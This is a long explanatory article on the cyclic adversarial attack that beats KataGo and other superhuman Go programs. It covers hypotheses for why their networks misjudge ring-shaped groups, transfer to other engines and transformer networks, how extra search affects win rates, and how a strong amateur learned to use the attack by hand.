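Japanese rules, which use territory scoring, differ more. A reply in *A mysterious corner*, a forum thread about KataGo's evaluations, names seki as a major point of difference. Japanese rules can also void a game because of repeated positions, as in a triple ko, where three ko fights are open at once. When Wang and colleagues sampled 50 of the adversary's wins for another experiment, they replaced one because it contained a very complicated triple ko. One game in 50 is not enough to change the overall result, but the ruleset can matter in such a game.

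The team did not run its adversary under territory scoring, so the case there rests mainly on the arithmetic. The only direct evidence is one game reported in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, where a user said they beat a KataGo bot with the ring method under "japanese rules, komi 6.5". A player who seems to be the same person is ranked 5 kyu, a middling amateur grade, according to a reply to RobertJasiek in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*. The bot used only 50 playouts, or search steps, per move, so the game is weak evidence about KataGo at full strength, but it does show the capture deciding a game under the scoring system furthest from Tromp-Taylor.

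The published settings for Pelrine's games are incomplete. *Human games*, the page that presents them, names the programs and most of their search budgets but gives no ruleset or komi. Wang and colleagues say they used the same Tromp-Taylor rules when they set up KataGo to play humans. That statement should cover Pelrine's game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, but probably not his 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo bot on KGS unconnected with the team. The missing settings matter less than they might because, in all four human wins that the paper illustrates, the program resigned before the game reached a count, either after losing its ring or once the ring could no longer escape.

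## Why KataGo and other Go programs misjudge ring-shaped groups

KataGo neglects its endangered rings because its network rates them as safe, which makes a defensive move look like a wasted turn.

### How wrong the estimates are

Wang and colleagues report that in most games the adversary wins, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

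The team measured the error with cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong predictions. If KataGo estimates its probability of winning as *p* and then loses, the penalty is −ln(1 − *p*). The penalty is 0.69 for an estimate of 50%, 4.61 for 99%, and 6.91 for 99.9%. In games that KataGo lost at 4,096 visits, the average penalty stayed above its level in self-play until about 40 to 50 moves from the end. This fits with KataGo's win estimate collapsing just before the capture, because KataGo can play on for dozens of moves after losing the ring.

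The adversary's own estimates moved more slowly and were less extreme. Its network is far smaller than KataGo's but had trained on these positions, so KataGo's errors probably don't come from a lack of size. Wang and colleagues suspect that the adversary sometimes misjudges rings too, which might be one reason it lets some trapped rings escape.

### Wu's hypothesis: counting round and round

The most detailed explanation is a hypothesis that David Wu, KataGo's creator, gave in comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post first titled *Go has been un-solved*. Wu was more than 70% confident that it captured the main reason for the error, even if some details turned out to be wrong.

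KataGo's network is convolutional. It stores sets of numbers for every point on the board, and each convolution computes new numbers for a point from the old ones at that point and the eight points around it. Information therefore travels one point at a time, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. To judge a long group, the network has to combine facts about stones that are far apart, and it does this by passing partial results along over dozens of steps. (KataGo also has layers that pool information from the whole board, but a summary of the whole board does not say which liberties a partial count has already included.)

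Wu thinks that training could easily lead such a network to count liberties by passing running totals along the stones of a group. If stone *i* has ℓ(*i*) liberties of its own, the total that leaves it in one direction after *t* steps is

T(*i*, *t*) = ℓ(*i*) + T(*i* − 1, *t* − 1),

where *i* − 1 is the stone behind it and every total starts at zero. The same thing happens in the other direction, and a stone's estimate for the whole group is its own liberties plus the totals arriving from both sides. In a line of stones, the totals stop growing once they have come all the way from the ends, and the answer is right. The method also works for a group with branches, as long as no branch leads back to where it started.

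A ring has no ends, so the totals keep going round and pick up the same liberties on every lap. Take a made-up group of 20 stones with six liberties, each next to only one stone. A stone with no liberties of its own would arrive at these estimates:

| Steps | Stones in an open line | Stones in a closed ring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 6 | 12 |
| 40 | 6 | 24 |
| 60 | 6 | 36 |

The figures only illustrate the arithmetic and do not come from KataGo's network.

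To count liberties correctly, the network would need to track which stones or liberties it had already included. A comment in *Natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard* describes this as a choice between defining a liberty count as the number of distinct empty points next to the group and defining it as a sum that spreads from stone to stone without going directly back to the previous stone. The first definition is mathematically neater, but the second needs less memory. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code to explore a set of connected points and forget to mark the ones already visited, so the code works on tree shapes but fails on loops. The comment presents this explanation as a guess, without direct evidence.

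Normal games do little to train the network in the harder method. Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of them contain a large ring whose safety is in doubt. In professional Go, a notable case comes up only every few years, and commentators treat it as news. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such rings come up constantly in training.

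The shortcut can also give the right answer about a ring for the wrong reason. In a post that luigi quotes in *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu mentions the "two-headed dragon", a ring that lives on eyes that would normally be false. A false eye fails because the opponent can cut off and capture some of the stones around it. In a ring, those stones may still connect to the rest of the group the other way round, so the eye works. A network that overrates rings will be right about many of these groups, so training on them won't correct it.

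In the same post, Wu says that the network may be counting eyes, liberties or both. Overcounting eyes would better explain KataGo's confidence. A group with many liberties can still lose a race to capture, so overcounting liberties should leave some uncertainty in KataGo's evaluation. But a group with two eyes is safe no matter what surrounds it, so if the network counts one eye twice going around a ring, it would treat the ring as permanently alive.

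Another reason to take the version with eyes seriously is that, according to Wang and colleagues, a hard-coded routine gives KataGo's network liberty counts as part of its input. KataGo's developers added this because Go programs sometimes failed to detect that a very large group was about to run out of liberties. The counts evidently aren't enough for the network to judge whether a surrounded ring will survive, but they make a simple miscount of liberties a less complete explanation than it would be for a program without them.

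As evidence, Wu edited positions that KataGo misjudged so that the surrounding group no longer formed a ring but the inner group remained shut in, and the misjudgment went away. The error appeared both in rings with mostly outside liberties and in rings that shared most of their liberties with the inner group. One commenter doubted that Wu had found the full explanation, because KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supported his view, since those problems have interior liberties but no large ring.

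The edits are good evidence that the ring itself matters, but they don't show that the network counts anything more than once, because any learned rule that overrated rings would produce the same results. Wang and colleagues also observed that KataGo can misjudge a ring with one stone missing. This doesn't quite fit a simple version of the hypothesis, because a running total that followed only connected stones should stop at the gap. Perhaps the network treats stones that are sure to connect as already connected, as human players often do, but that is a further guess.

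### Inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for where in KataGo's network a closed ring starts to make a difference. They compared activations, the numbers that each layer produces, on pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and one with a break in it. They ran the network without search.

They made the first pair by hand. Swapping the colours of two neighbouring stones closed or broke the ring without changing the score, the liberties or fate of any stones, or the best moves. The second pair came from a game between a team member and KataGo. Changing the colour of one stone altered the score by at most a point and did not change the winner. KataGo's ring was already lost in both pairs, but many versions of KataGo's network gave very different evaluations of the two boards in each pair. Since the correct judgment was the same for both boards, at least one of the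 evaluations had to be badly wrong.

In a third pair, based on one of the adversary's games, the ring was alive and KataGo was winning. The team moved one stone by one space to complete the ring or leave it open. They also made a control pair in which the ring was open in both positions and the changed stone did not affect it.

Each layer of this network has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. Breaking the ring made little difference at layer 25, but at layer 26 it changed two or three channels across the entire board. The same channels stood out in the first two pairs, and more faintly in the third. They showed nothing unusual in the control pair, so they weren't reacting to just any small change.

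The team also tested nine versions of the network, from different stages of KataGo's training, on the complete-ring position from the second pair. The two latest versions had trained on ring-shaped groups. At layer 26, the latest version differed from the one the adversary had trained against in the same channels that changed when the ring was broken.

The retrained networks already differed noticeably from the others by about layer 21, and the latest one had started to diverge before that, so something relevant to rings seems to happen before layer 26. Wang and colleagues say that the channels at layer 26 may be the part that the problem affects most strongly, rather than its root.

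The channels might, for example, hold the network's conclusion that a group is very safe. They would then change in the same way whether the network had counted liberties repeatedly, counted eyes repeatedly or made some other error. A better test of cause would be to alter the channels while the network is running, which the team suggests as a possible intervention, and see whether it then judges the ring correctly. Even if it did, this would only show that the error passes through layer 26, while Wu's hypothesis is about how the error arises.

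Research on other Go networks hasn't explained the misjudgment either. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, which studies how the program Leela Zero reads a tactic called a ladder, uses liberties as an example of something a network should understand for groups of any size or shape. That expectation seems to fail for ring-shaped groups. In *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a researcher who had studied Leela Zero's policy network thought a rough explanation of the cyclic attack would probably not be hard to find. She had not looked for one, and a group that had worked on a related problem about counting liberties had made little progress.

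More recent studies have found comparable errors in positions without rings. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a problem in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones, then captures stones in return. The solver's network, of the same general type as KataGo's, gave some of the positions the opposite of the correct value. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) found a more basic difficulty in a language model that plays Go, which could not reliably tell whether a move left a group with exactly one liberty. The first result fits Wu's point about rare shapes, but neither study tests whether a network counts round a ring.

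### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

If the error came from a bug in KataGo's code, or from an accident in the training of one network, programs that other people wrote and trained should not share it. Wang and colleagues therefore tested zero-shot transfer by running the cyclic adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two programs it had never trained against.

| Opponent | Search per move | Adversary's wins | Games | Win rate |
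| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leela Zero | Up to 40,000 visits | 8 | 132 | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 rollouts (search steps) | 5 | 142 | 3.5% |

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo both used their final networks. With these settings, each won most of its games against KataGo at 128 visits, the estimated threshold of superhuman play. The adversary was also at a disadvantage during play because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, so the two programs kept making moves it had not predicted. Adapting it to them would have taken a lot of extra software work.

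Winning 6.1% or 3.5% of games sounds like failure. In *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, one commenter initially took the low figures to mean that the trouble lay with one particular program. A member of Wang and colleagues' team answered with a calculation based on Elo ratings, which turn differences in strength into expected results. For a player who wins a fraction *w* of games, the expected gap in rating is

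400 × log₁₀((1 − *w*) / *w*).

A win rate of 3.5% corresponds to a rating gap of about 576 points. The top-rated human had 3,828 points at the time, so someone who beat that player in 3.5% of games would be rated about 3,250, enough for a place among the world's top 250. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are stronger than that player, so an ordinary opponent would need an even higher rating to beat them as often as the adversary did.

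The adversary plays like a novice, so it would almost never win these games on general strength alone. The team also reports that the adversary beat both programs by capturing rings, so luck or an unrelated weakness is a poor explanation. The commenter withdrew the objection.

The results are much weaker evidence of how vulnerable each program is. The adversary won so few games that the 95% intervals for its win rate are wide, roughly 3% to 12% against Leela Zero and 1% to 8% against ELF OpenGo. There is no good reason to call one of these programs safer than the other. Nor is there good reason to call either safer than KataGo, since the adversary had learned to exploit KataGo in particular. Even among KataGo's own networks, the attack transferred well to one from about a quarter of the way through training but poorly to a much earlier one. A comment in *Beyond the Board* suggests that any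 one adversary will probably find only one or two of the many available weaknesses, somewhat by chance.

Wu expected that an adversary trained directly against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would win consistently. That is plausible, but the transfer games don't test it. They show only that these programs can lose a ring-shaped group in a full game against an attacker that doesn't adapt to how they play.

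Wu had also run Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo (another independent program of the same type) by hand to see what their networks predicted in chosen positions. He wrote that "they all very massively misevaluate cyclic group situations just like KataGo". He thought the programs' different habits might make the trap harder or easier to set, but that the lack of training against those programs probably mattered more.

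### FineArt, Golaxy and Sai

The evidence is less direct for FineArt and Golaxy, two strong Chinese programs whose code is not public. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* says they likely follow the same design principles as the other programs. Both appear at the end of a video that shows several programs misjudging the same positions with rings. The team cited this video early on but warned that misjudging a prepared position does not prove that someone could reach it from an empty board.

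Better evidence for FineArt came later. Wang and colleagues list human use of the cyclic attack against FineArt, Sai, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo among the results that others have reproduced. The list doesn't include the number of games or the search settings, so it supports the claim that people have won this way but not any claim about how often.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* also names Golaxy among the programs that the attack works against, but the most specific evidence for it is still the video. The support for each program looks like this:

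| Program | Games won by the adversary | Reported human use of the attack | Reported errors on test positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leela Zero | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| ELF OpenGo | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| FineArt | Not tested | Yes | Yes |
| Sai | Not tested | Yes | None cited |
| MiniGo | Not tested | None cited | Yes |
| Golaxy | Not tested | None cited | Yes |

The evidence varies, but a coding error confined to KataGo would not easily explain it. However, the six programs are not independent tests, because they use convolutional networks and the open ones learned mainly by playing against themselves. They also don't cover every possible way to build a Go program.

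### A program without convolutions

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* replaces KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer to test whether convolutional networks are the cause. The transformer divides the board into patches of two points by two, and any patch can draw on information from any other in a single layer, so information no longer has to travel round a ring one stone at a time. If that slow travel were the whole cause, the new program should have had much less trouble with rings.

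The team kept KataGo's inputs and outputs and trained the program on games that transformer networks had played against themselves. Training took 563 GPU-days, starting with a four-layer network and ending with a 16-layer one. The team estimates that the program was just below the best human level at 32,768 visits per move and superhuman at 65,536. It reached ninth place on the Go server KGS and won two of three games against professionals. In the game it lost, it made a mistake in the flying dagger opening, which KataGo had been specially trained to play but this program had not.

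The original cyclic adversary, with no further training, beat the new transformer program in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, a setting at which the program was well below its full strength. The adversary was still far too weak to win by ordinary play. In the four wins that FAR AI displays, the margins range from 86½ to 130½ points.

After another 409 GPU-days of training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. In one unusual game on FAR AI's page, the transformer completed a ring at move 248 and captured the group inside it at move 255, which is the defence a person would recommend. The adversary then played back into the space and set up a new inner group. By move 283 the ring could no longer escape, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

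The team also trained a small convolutional network with the same settings as the transformer. It too was highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, so the weakness is not unique to transformers. Both networks became easier for the original adversary to beat as they improved at ordinary Go. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so transformers may have a slight advantage.

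Making the 16-layer transformer slightly deeper is unlikely to fix its misjudgment of rings. If it had too few layers to judge a large ring, smaller boards should help. But the retrained adversary still beat it on 13×13 boards, and the team built an 11×11 position by hand that it misjudged at 512 visits. The team doesn't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would do better.

FAR AI concludes that the experiment rules out convolutional networks as the root cause. The experiment shows that a program can have this weakness without convolutions, but not that convolutions play no part in KataGo's version of the error, since the two kinds of network could go wrong in different ways. A transformer could also learn to add up liberties from neighbour to neighbour, even though its design allows a better method, because the shortcut works in almost every training game. The experiment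 therefore weakens the part of Wu's explanation about convolutions more than the part about rare shapes. Before the experiment, Wu had written that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* also discusses a hybrid of the two designs, introduced in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024). It describes the hybrid as stronger than a convolutional network of similar size and more robust on a set of ring positions, but still vulnerable.

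*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* names self-play as a likely cause, since convolutions are no longer a sufficient explanation. A program that plays only copies of itself faces opponents that misjudge the same groups. Neither side is likely to attack a ring, so the mistake rarely leads to a loss and the network gets little chance to correct it. This explanation fits the evidence, but no experiment has isolated the effect of self-play. The hybrid network learned from existing games instead of playing its own, but convolutional programs had produced many of those games, which limits its value as a comparison.

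The two explanations can work together. A commenter in *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* imagined a network that cannot learn the general idea of a ring. After losing to a ring in one corner, it might learn to treat rings there as dangerous but still lose to the same trick in another corner. The network's design would make the general lesson hard to learn, and the choice of opponents would determine which specific cases it learned.

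### Ladders and other known weaknesses

Strong Go programs had well-known weaknesses before the cyclic attack, including ladders. The ladder is often the first tactic a beginner learns. One player threatens to capture a stone, and the other has only one move that escapes. The attacker then has only one move that renews the threat, and the same shape repeats diagonally across the board. The attacker captures the whole chain if it reaches the edge or the attacker's other stones, but if it reaches friendly stones, it escapes and usually leaves the attacker's position badly damaged.

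A person can follow a ladder easily because there are almost no choices to consider, but a network has to connect a fight on one side of the board with a stone on the other, dozens of moves away. Wang and colleagues, drawing on discussions with Wu, say that programs can misread ladders even with thousands of search steps. KataGo avoids most of these errors because a separate hard-coded routine reads ladders and gives the results to the network.

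Other weaknesses are less reliable for an attacker. Mirroring the program's moves sometimes works, but over a long game the program will often play a good move that happens to break the symmetry. The team also built a position in which Black can win simply by keeping several columns of stones connected. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. However, the position looks nothing like a real game, and a program would have many chances to avoid it.

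Wang and colleagues consider the cyclic attack more serious because it works against top programs that search heavily, regularly wins the game, and does not depend on an exact position or sequence of moves. Wu already knew about part of the problem. He had tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero a couple of years earlier and found that they often misjudged two-headed dragons, but he had not seen a program that deliberately steered games towards such shapes. Wang and colleagues did not know about the weakness until their adversary found it.

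### A software fault or a mistake at Go

If Wu is right, the error closely resembles an ordinary programming bug in which a loop doesn't record the points it has already visited. A person who could beat a professional also would not leave a huge group to die when a beginner could save it. For both reasons, the loss can look like a malfunction.

A software fault normally means that a program's code doesn't do what it should. In these games, KataGo's code applied the rules correctly, ran the search and chose legal moves. The network had learned from its games how to judge whether a group would live, and what it learned was wrong for ring-shaped groups. Programs with separate code and training learned a similar error.

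Judging whether a group can live is also one of the main skills in Go. A person who loses a group because they thought it had enough liberties and played elsewhere has made a mistake at the game, even if the cause was a bad habit of counting. The same is true of KataGo, even though its developers may reasonably treat the weakness as a bug to fix.

In the passing games, KataGo's network had misjudged the formal count. Here it misjudges whether a group will live.

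## Whether deeper search prevents the loss

Critics of the passing attack dismissed its wins because KataGo was playing without its normal search. In the Reddit discussion of *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, one of them objected that breaking the policy network alone did not show "that the entire KataGo system is vulnerable". The user ummicantthinkof1 suggested that KataGo's network had learned from games with hundreds of search steps per move, so it naturally failed when it had far fewer.

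Adam Gleave accepted the criticism, but in the same Reddit discussion of *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* he doubted that search could fully make up for a network that was badly wrong about something. A search rarely reaches the end of the game, so it relies on the value head's estimate wherever it stops. He therefore expected more search to make such a problem less severe without removing it. He called this an open empirical question, and the cyclic attack gave the team a way to test it.

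### How strong KataGo is at each budget

Wang and colleagues derived their figure of 128 visits for superhuman play from a chain of comparisons between programs. They started with ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players, and worked down to KataGo without search. The ratings are Elo points on the scale of a website that ranks professional players.

| Player | Estimated rating |
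| --- | --- |
| Top-ranked human at the time | 3,845 |
| ELF OpenGo, early network, 80,000 visits | 4,245 or more |
| ELF OpenGo, final network, 80,000 visits | 4,395 or more |
| KataGo's 2019 network, 80,000 visits | 4,395 or more |
| KataGo's 2019 network, 1,600 visits | about 3,561 |
| KataGo's strongest network, no search | about 2,738 |

The team placed ELF OpenGo roughly 400 points above the world's best human player by assuming that it would win at least 90% of their games. ELF OpenGo's developers had measured the 150-point gap between its two networks. KataGo's 2019 network had done slightly better than ELF OpenGo's final network when both used 1,600 visits, so the team assumed that the two would be about equal at 80,000 visits.

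Ratings in games between KataGo networks rise by a roughly constant amount each time the number of visits doubles. The team extended this trend to estimate that the 2019 network would lose 834 rating points if its visits dropped from 80,000 to 1,600, or about 148 points per halving. KataGo's strongest network, playing without search, won 27 of 3,200 games against the 2019 network at 1,600 visits, a gap of about 823 points.

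Without search, KataGo is rated 2,738, the level of a weak professional. With 8 visits, it gains about 325 points and would be among the world's top 500 players. With 512 visits, it gains about 1,762 points over its rating without search and reaches 4,500. The top human would expect to win only about 2% of games against a player with that rating.

The team also compared its estimate for KataGo without search with the rankings of human players. Three KataGo bots on the Go server KGS, running a very slightly weaker network without search, ranked between 31st and 35th. The European players the team identified near them ranked from 6th to 78th in Europe. Online rankings are a rough guide, since people concentrate less online than in tournaments and some may secretly use programs. Still, this result fits the rating of a weak professional fairly well.

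The estimate at the start of the chain is less certain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that 20 wins in 20 games are compatible with a true win rate as low as 83%. If that were ELF OpenGo's win rate against the top player, the rating of every program in the table would fall by about 120 points, but KataGo at 512 visits would still be more than 500 points above the best human.

The choice of starting point can matter much more than this. When the team estimated the strength of a copy of AlphaZero with 800 visits, it got 3,174, 3,419 or 3,813 points, depending on which older program it started from and how strong it took that program to be. Those calculations covered much larger gaps in strength, so they are less reliable than the one for KataGo. Even so, the exact threshold of 128 visits deserves some caution. The main cyclic results used 4,096 visits, which is far enough above 128 to allow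 for a large error in the threshold.

All of these calculations assume that strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C even more often. The cyclic attack violates this assumption. The adversary won 97.3% of its games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits. On the Elo scale, that would put it more than 600 points above KataGo, at over 5,100, but it ranked as a novice in games against people.

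The estimates are still useful. Every match in the chain is between players trying to play good Go in general, so the estimates describe how KataGo does against ordinary opponents. That is enough to tell whether it was playing at its usual strength when it lost, but not to predict how it will do against an opponent trained to exploit it.

### How a search can overlook the saving move

With the constant from Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the total that decides which of its own moves KataGo explores next is

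average value + 1.1 × policy probability × √(visits so far) / (1 + visits to this move).

A move that the search has not tried yet has no average value. KataGo then uses the value of the current position and subtracts

0.2 × √(total policy probability of the moves already tried).

This discourages the search from spreading itself too thinly, but it also delays moves that the policy head considers unlikely.

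Suppose KataGo has a ring in danger and there are only two moves to consider. One takes a large area elsewhere, and the other saves the ring. The policy head gives the first move a probability of 99.9% and the second 0.1%. The value head puts KataGo's chance of winning at 0.99 because it thinks the ring is safe. After 1,000 visits, all of them to the first move, the totals are:

- Playing elsewhere: 0.99 + 1.1 × 0.999 × 31.6 / 1,001 ≈ 1.02
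- Saving the ring: 0.79 + 1.1 × 0.001 × 31.6 / 1 ≈ 0.82

The search keeps exploring the first move until the second term for the saving move grows enough to make up the difference, which takes a surprisingly long time.

| Policy probability of the saving move | Visits before the search first tries it |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | about 500 |
| 0.1% | about 35,000 |
| 0.01% | about 3.3 million |

These positions are made up and use the 2019 constants, so the numbers are not measurements of KataGo in the actual games. In these examples, making the move ten times less likely multiplies the number of visits needed by 70 to 100, so a tenfold increase in search can make no difference to a particular mistake.

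Trying the saving move once during search is not enough to prevent the loss. Suppose the move has a policy probability of 0.1%, and the value head rates the position after it at 0.98, compared with 0.99 for playing elsewhere. The saving move then gets only about 100 of the first million visits, and KataGo almost certainly plays elsewhere.

Wu had noticed a similar problem in training, where KataGo adds random noise to its policy so that the search tries unexpected moves. The search sometimes dropped a good move after a poor first evaluation, so he made it give such moves a minimum number of extra visits during training. But when KataGo misjudges a ring, extra visits to the saving move may just repeat the same wrong evaluation.

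To play correctly, KataGo's search usually has to find that playing elsewhere loses, which means following the opponent's attack until the ring is captured or its fate becomes obvious. But the search uses the same network to predict the opponent's moves, and a network that evaluates the ring as safe assigns little probability to attacking it. When moves have equal values, the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to their policy probabilities. If each attacking move has a probability of 2%, a sequence with two of them gets about one visit in 2,500, one with three gets one in 125,000, and one with four gets one in 6.25 million. KataGo's own possible replies divide the visits further.

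Once the search is deep enough to reach the capture, it can correct its evaluation quickly. It models the opponent as choosing the moves that are worst for KataGo, so it starts to concentrate on the attack. This may explain why KataGo's estimated chance of winning sometimes falls from above 99% to below 1% within a couple of moves.

The user ummicantthinkof1 had argued that strong programs often play oddly when far ahead, but return to normal play as the game gets closer and then win easily. KataGo can't recover this way in the cyclic games, because the position looks safely won until a single capture moves the margin by more than 100 points.

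### Win rates up to ten million visits

The win rate at 4,096 visits answered the complaint that KataGo had been too weak to count as superhuman, but not the complaint that it was searching less than it would in normal use. One commenter in *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* called KataGo's search in the new attack "handily superhuman" but much less than people would typically use. Wu had said serious matches use millions or tens of millions of visits per move. Wang and colleagues therefore ran two more series against the ordinary KataGo, giving it one million and then ten million visits while keeping the adversary at 600.

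| KataGo's visits per move | Pass-alive defence | Search threads | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1 | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% | 94.3–96.9% |
| 4,096 | No | 1 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96.1–98.2% |
| 1 million | No | 10 | 41 of 50 | 82% | 68.6–91.4% |
| 10 million | No | 1,024 | 36 of 50 | 72% | 57.5–83.8% |

The intervals are Clopper-Pearson intervals, a standard way to show how uncertain a win rate is given the number of games. (An appendix to the paper mentions a win rate of 76.7% at ten million visits, but the main text and FAR AI's page of game records both give 72%.)

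More search clearly helped KataGo. The interval for the adversary's win rate against the ordinary program at 4,096 visits lies entirely above the intervals for one million and ten million. It is much less certain that ten million visits helped more than one million, because 41 wins and 36 wins in 50 games could easily come from the same underlying win rate. Even at ten million visits, the bottom of the interval is above 50%, so the adversary was very probably still the favourite.

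The comparison is slightly unfair to KataGo at the highest visit counts because the search used so many threads. Multiple threads save time by exploring several branches at once, but each thread has to choose a branch before the results from the others are available. More threads therefore tend to make the program weaker for a fixed number of visits. KataGo was probably weaker with ten million visits on 1,024 threads than it would have been with ten million on one thread. The team used so many threads because the games would otherwise have taken too long.

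Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The shortest of the eight sample games that FAR AI shows at this setting lasted 306 moves, so KataGo's moves alone would take over six days at that speed. ELF OpenGo used less than a hundredth as much search in its games against professionals. It would be hard to argue that KataGo lost these games because it searched less than it normally does.

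Some of the fall in the adversary's win rate could come from the adversary making more mistakes, because it predicted KataGo's replies without accounting for KataGo's search. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits did not help, perhaps because it still expected the wrong replies.

Kellin Pelrine examined 50 games between the adversary and KataGo at one million visits. The adversary won 41 and lost nine. In five of the losses, it had trapped a ring and had a winning position, but then let KataGo escape. KataGo had therefore reached a losing position in 46 of the 50 games.

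The team returned to those five positions and let the adversary simulate KataGo with search. The adversary found the right move in two positions with 10 simulated visits, three with 1,000, four with 10,000, and all five with 100,000. Simulating 100 visits would bring the adversary's search to about 60,000 visits per move, still far fewer than KataGo's million. A better model of KataGo might therefore have raised the win rate with modest extra computation, though the team tested this only on selected positions at one million visits.

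Search can help a retrained KataGo more. FAR AI reports that one adversary's win rate against a retrained version fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536. *Iterated adversarial training* reports a fall from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096 for another adversary and retrained version.

### Finding the last winning move

More search may affect KataGo's win rate in several ways. KataGo may evaluate rings more accurately, form fewer of them, or play moves that the adversary does not predict. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues took positions in which KataGo already had a ring in danger and tested how much search it needed to find the right move.

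The researchers began with ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits with the pass-alive defence. The opponent was an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained only against KataGo at up to 256 visits. In each game, Pelrine identified the last position from which KataGo could still have won. He chose games in which the right and wrong moves were fairly decisive, because many positions contain threats that only postpone the outcome. The researchers then increased KataGo's search in steps and recorded its top-ranked move at each step.

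| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten positions. That is about 300 times as many visits as it used when it lost, but still practical for someone analysing a game. The result is good evidence that search improves KataGo's evaluation of rings, because the positions stayed the same and the adversary's later play could not affect the outcome.

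A stronger adversary can make the danger harder to see. The team compared 25 games KataGo lost at the lower search budget with 25 it lost to the finished adversary at ten million visits. In each game, they counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to win until the fastest possible capture of the ring, including any delaying moves KataGo actually played. The count averaged 6.36 moves in the lower-search games and 8.36 in the higher-search games.

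A difference this large would occur by chance only about 1.4% of the time if the two kinds of game had the same average. The adversaries were also different, so the result doesn't show that the adversary adjusted its traps to KataGo's search during a game. The finished version had trained against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits and had probably learned to prefer longer traps. Selection also explains some of the difference, because deeper search would have caught many of the shorter traps and those games would not appear among the losses. Wang and colleagues think this selection effect was small because the adversary won most of its games.

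The adversary's training history supports the idea that it learned longer traps. Until nearly 500 million training steps, it struggled against KataGo with search, and many of its traps had fewer than three moves between KataGo's last chance and the capture. Towards the end of training, at 545 million steps, it produced longer traps and started to win consistently against KataGo with more search.

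Six of the 25 lower-search games had a three-move trap, while no game at ten million visits had a trap shorter than five moves. When the team tested the six short traps separately, KataGo found the right move in none at 5,000 visits, two at 50,000 and five at 500,000. It missed the move in the last position at one million visits but found it at 2.5 million. KataGo can therefore miss a three-move trap even with a fairly large search, but probably not with the ten million visits used in the longest games.

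### Why a billion visits still failed

The team also took five positions from randomly chosen games that the ordinary KataGo had lost to the finished adversary at one million visits. As before, each was KataGo's last chance to win. Given one billion visits on each position, KataGo chose a losing move in all five. FAR AI's records show that KataGo lost the original games by 97½ to 189½ points.

This result differs from that of the earlier study, in which half a million visits were usually enough, largely because of how the team chose the positions. KataGo had missed the danger in the ten earlier positions at 1,600 visits, so some of them needed only a little more search. It had missed the danger in all five later positions at one million visits. If half a million visits had been enough to find the danger, KataGo would probably have found it during the game, and the position would not have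 been in the sample.

The opponents differed as well, and the finished adversary tended to set longer traps. In the example where each attacking move had a 2% probability, each additional one made the important sequence 50 times rarer in the search. The billion-visit test used 1,000 times as much search, which would cover fewer than two more such moves. KataGo's actual probabilities vary by position, but the example shows how a thousandfold increase in search can fail in one position while a small increase is enough in another.

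Five positions are too few to estimate how often KataGo would fail with a billion visits. If it could solve half of all such positions with that much search, it would still fail on all five about 3% of the time. But the test is strong evidence that KataGo cannot solve some positions from real games even with a billion visits.

Unlimited search would prevent every mistake because it would follow every possible continuation to the end of the game and would not need the value head. A billion visits per move is far short of that, but it is about 100 times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other. At the speed implied by the ten-million-visit games, it would take more than four days per move. Within practical limits, more search makes KataGo lose less often to the cyclic attack but does not remove the weakness. Insufficient search, the main objection to the passing wins, therefore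 does not explain the cyclic ones.

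## How people learned to win with the attack by hand

The trained adversary consulted KataGo's network throughout its games. Kellin Pelrine learned the adversary's strategy by studying records of its games, then beat KataGo and other programs without computer help during play.

### Pelrine's level

Pelrine, an author of the paper, was the team's Go expert. The Financial Times described him as "one level below the top amateur ranking". *Game analysis* gives his level as 6 dan, which fits that description because the amateur scale usually stops at 7 dan. *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* cites the same grade from an American database of rated players and compares it to the chess title of international master, which is one below grandmaster.

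He is therefore a strong player, though not a professional. Each amateur grade is worth about one handicap stone. A player of 5 kyu, a middling grade, is ten grades below him and would need more than the usual maximum of nine stones to have an even chance against him.

### The method

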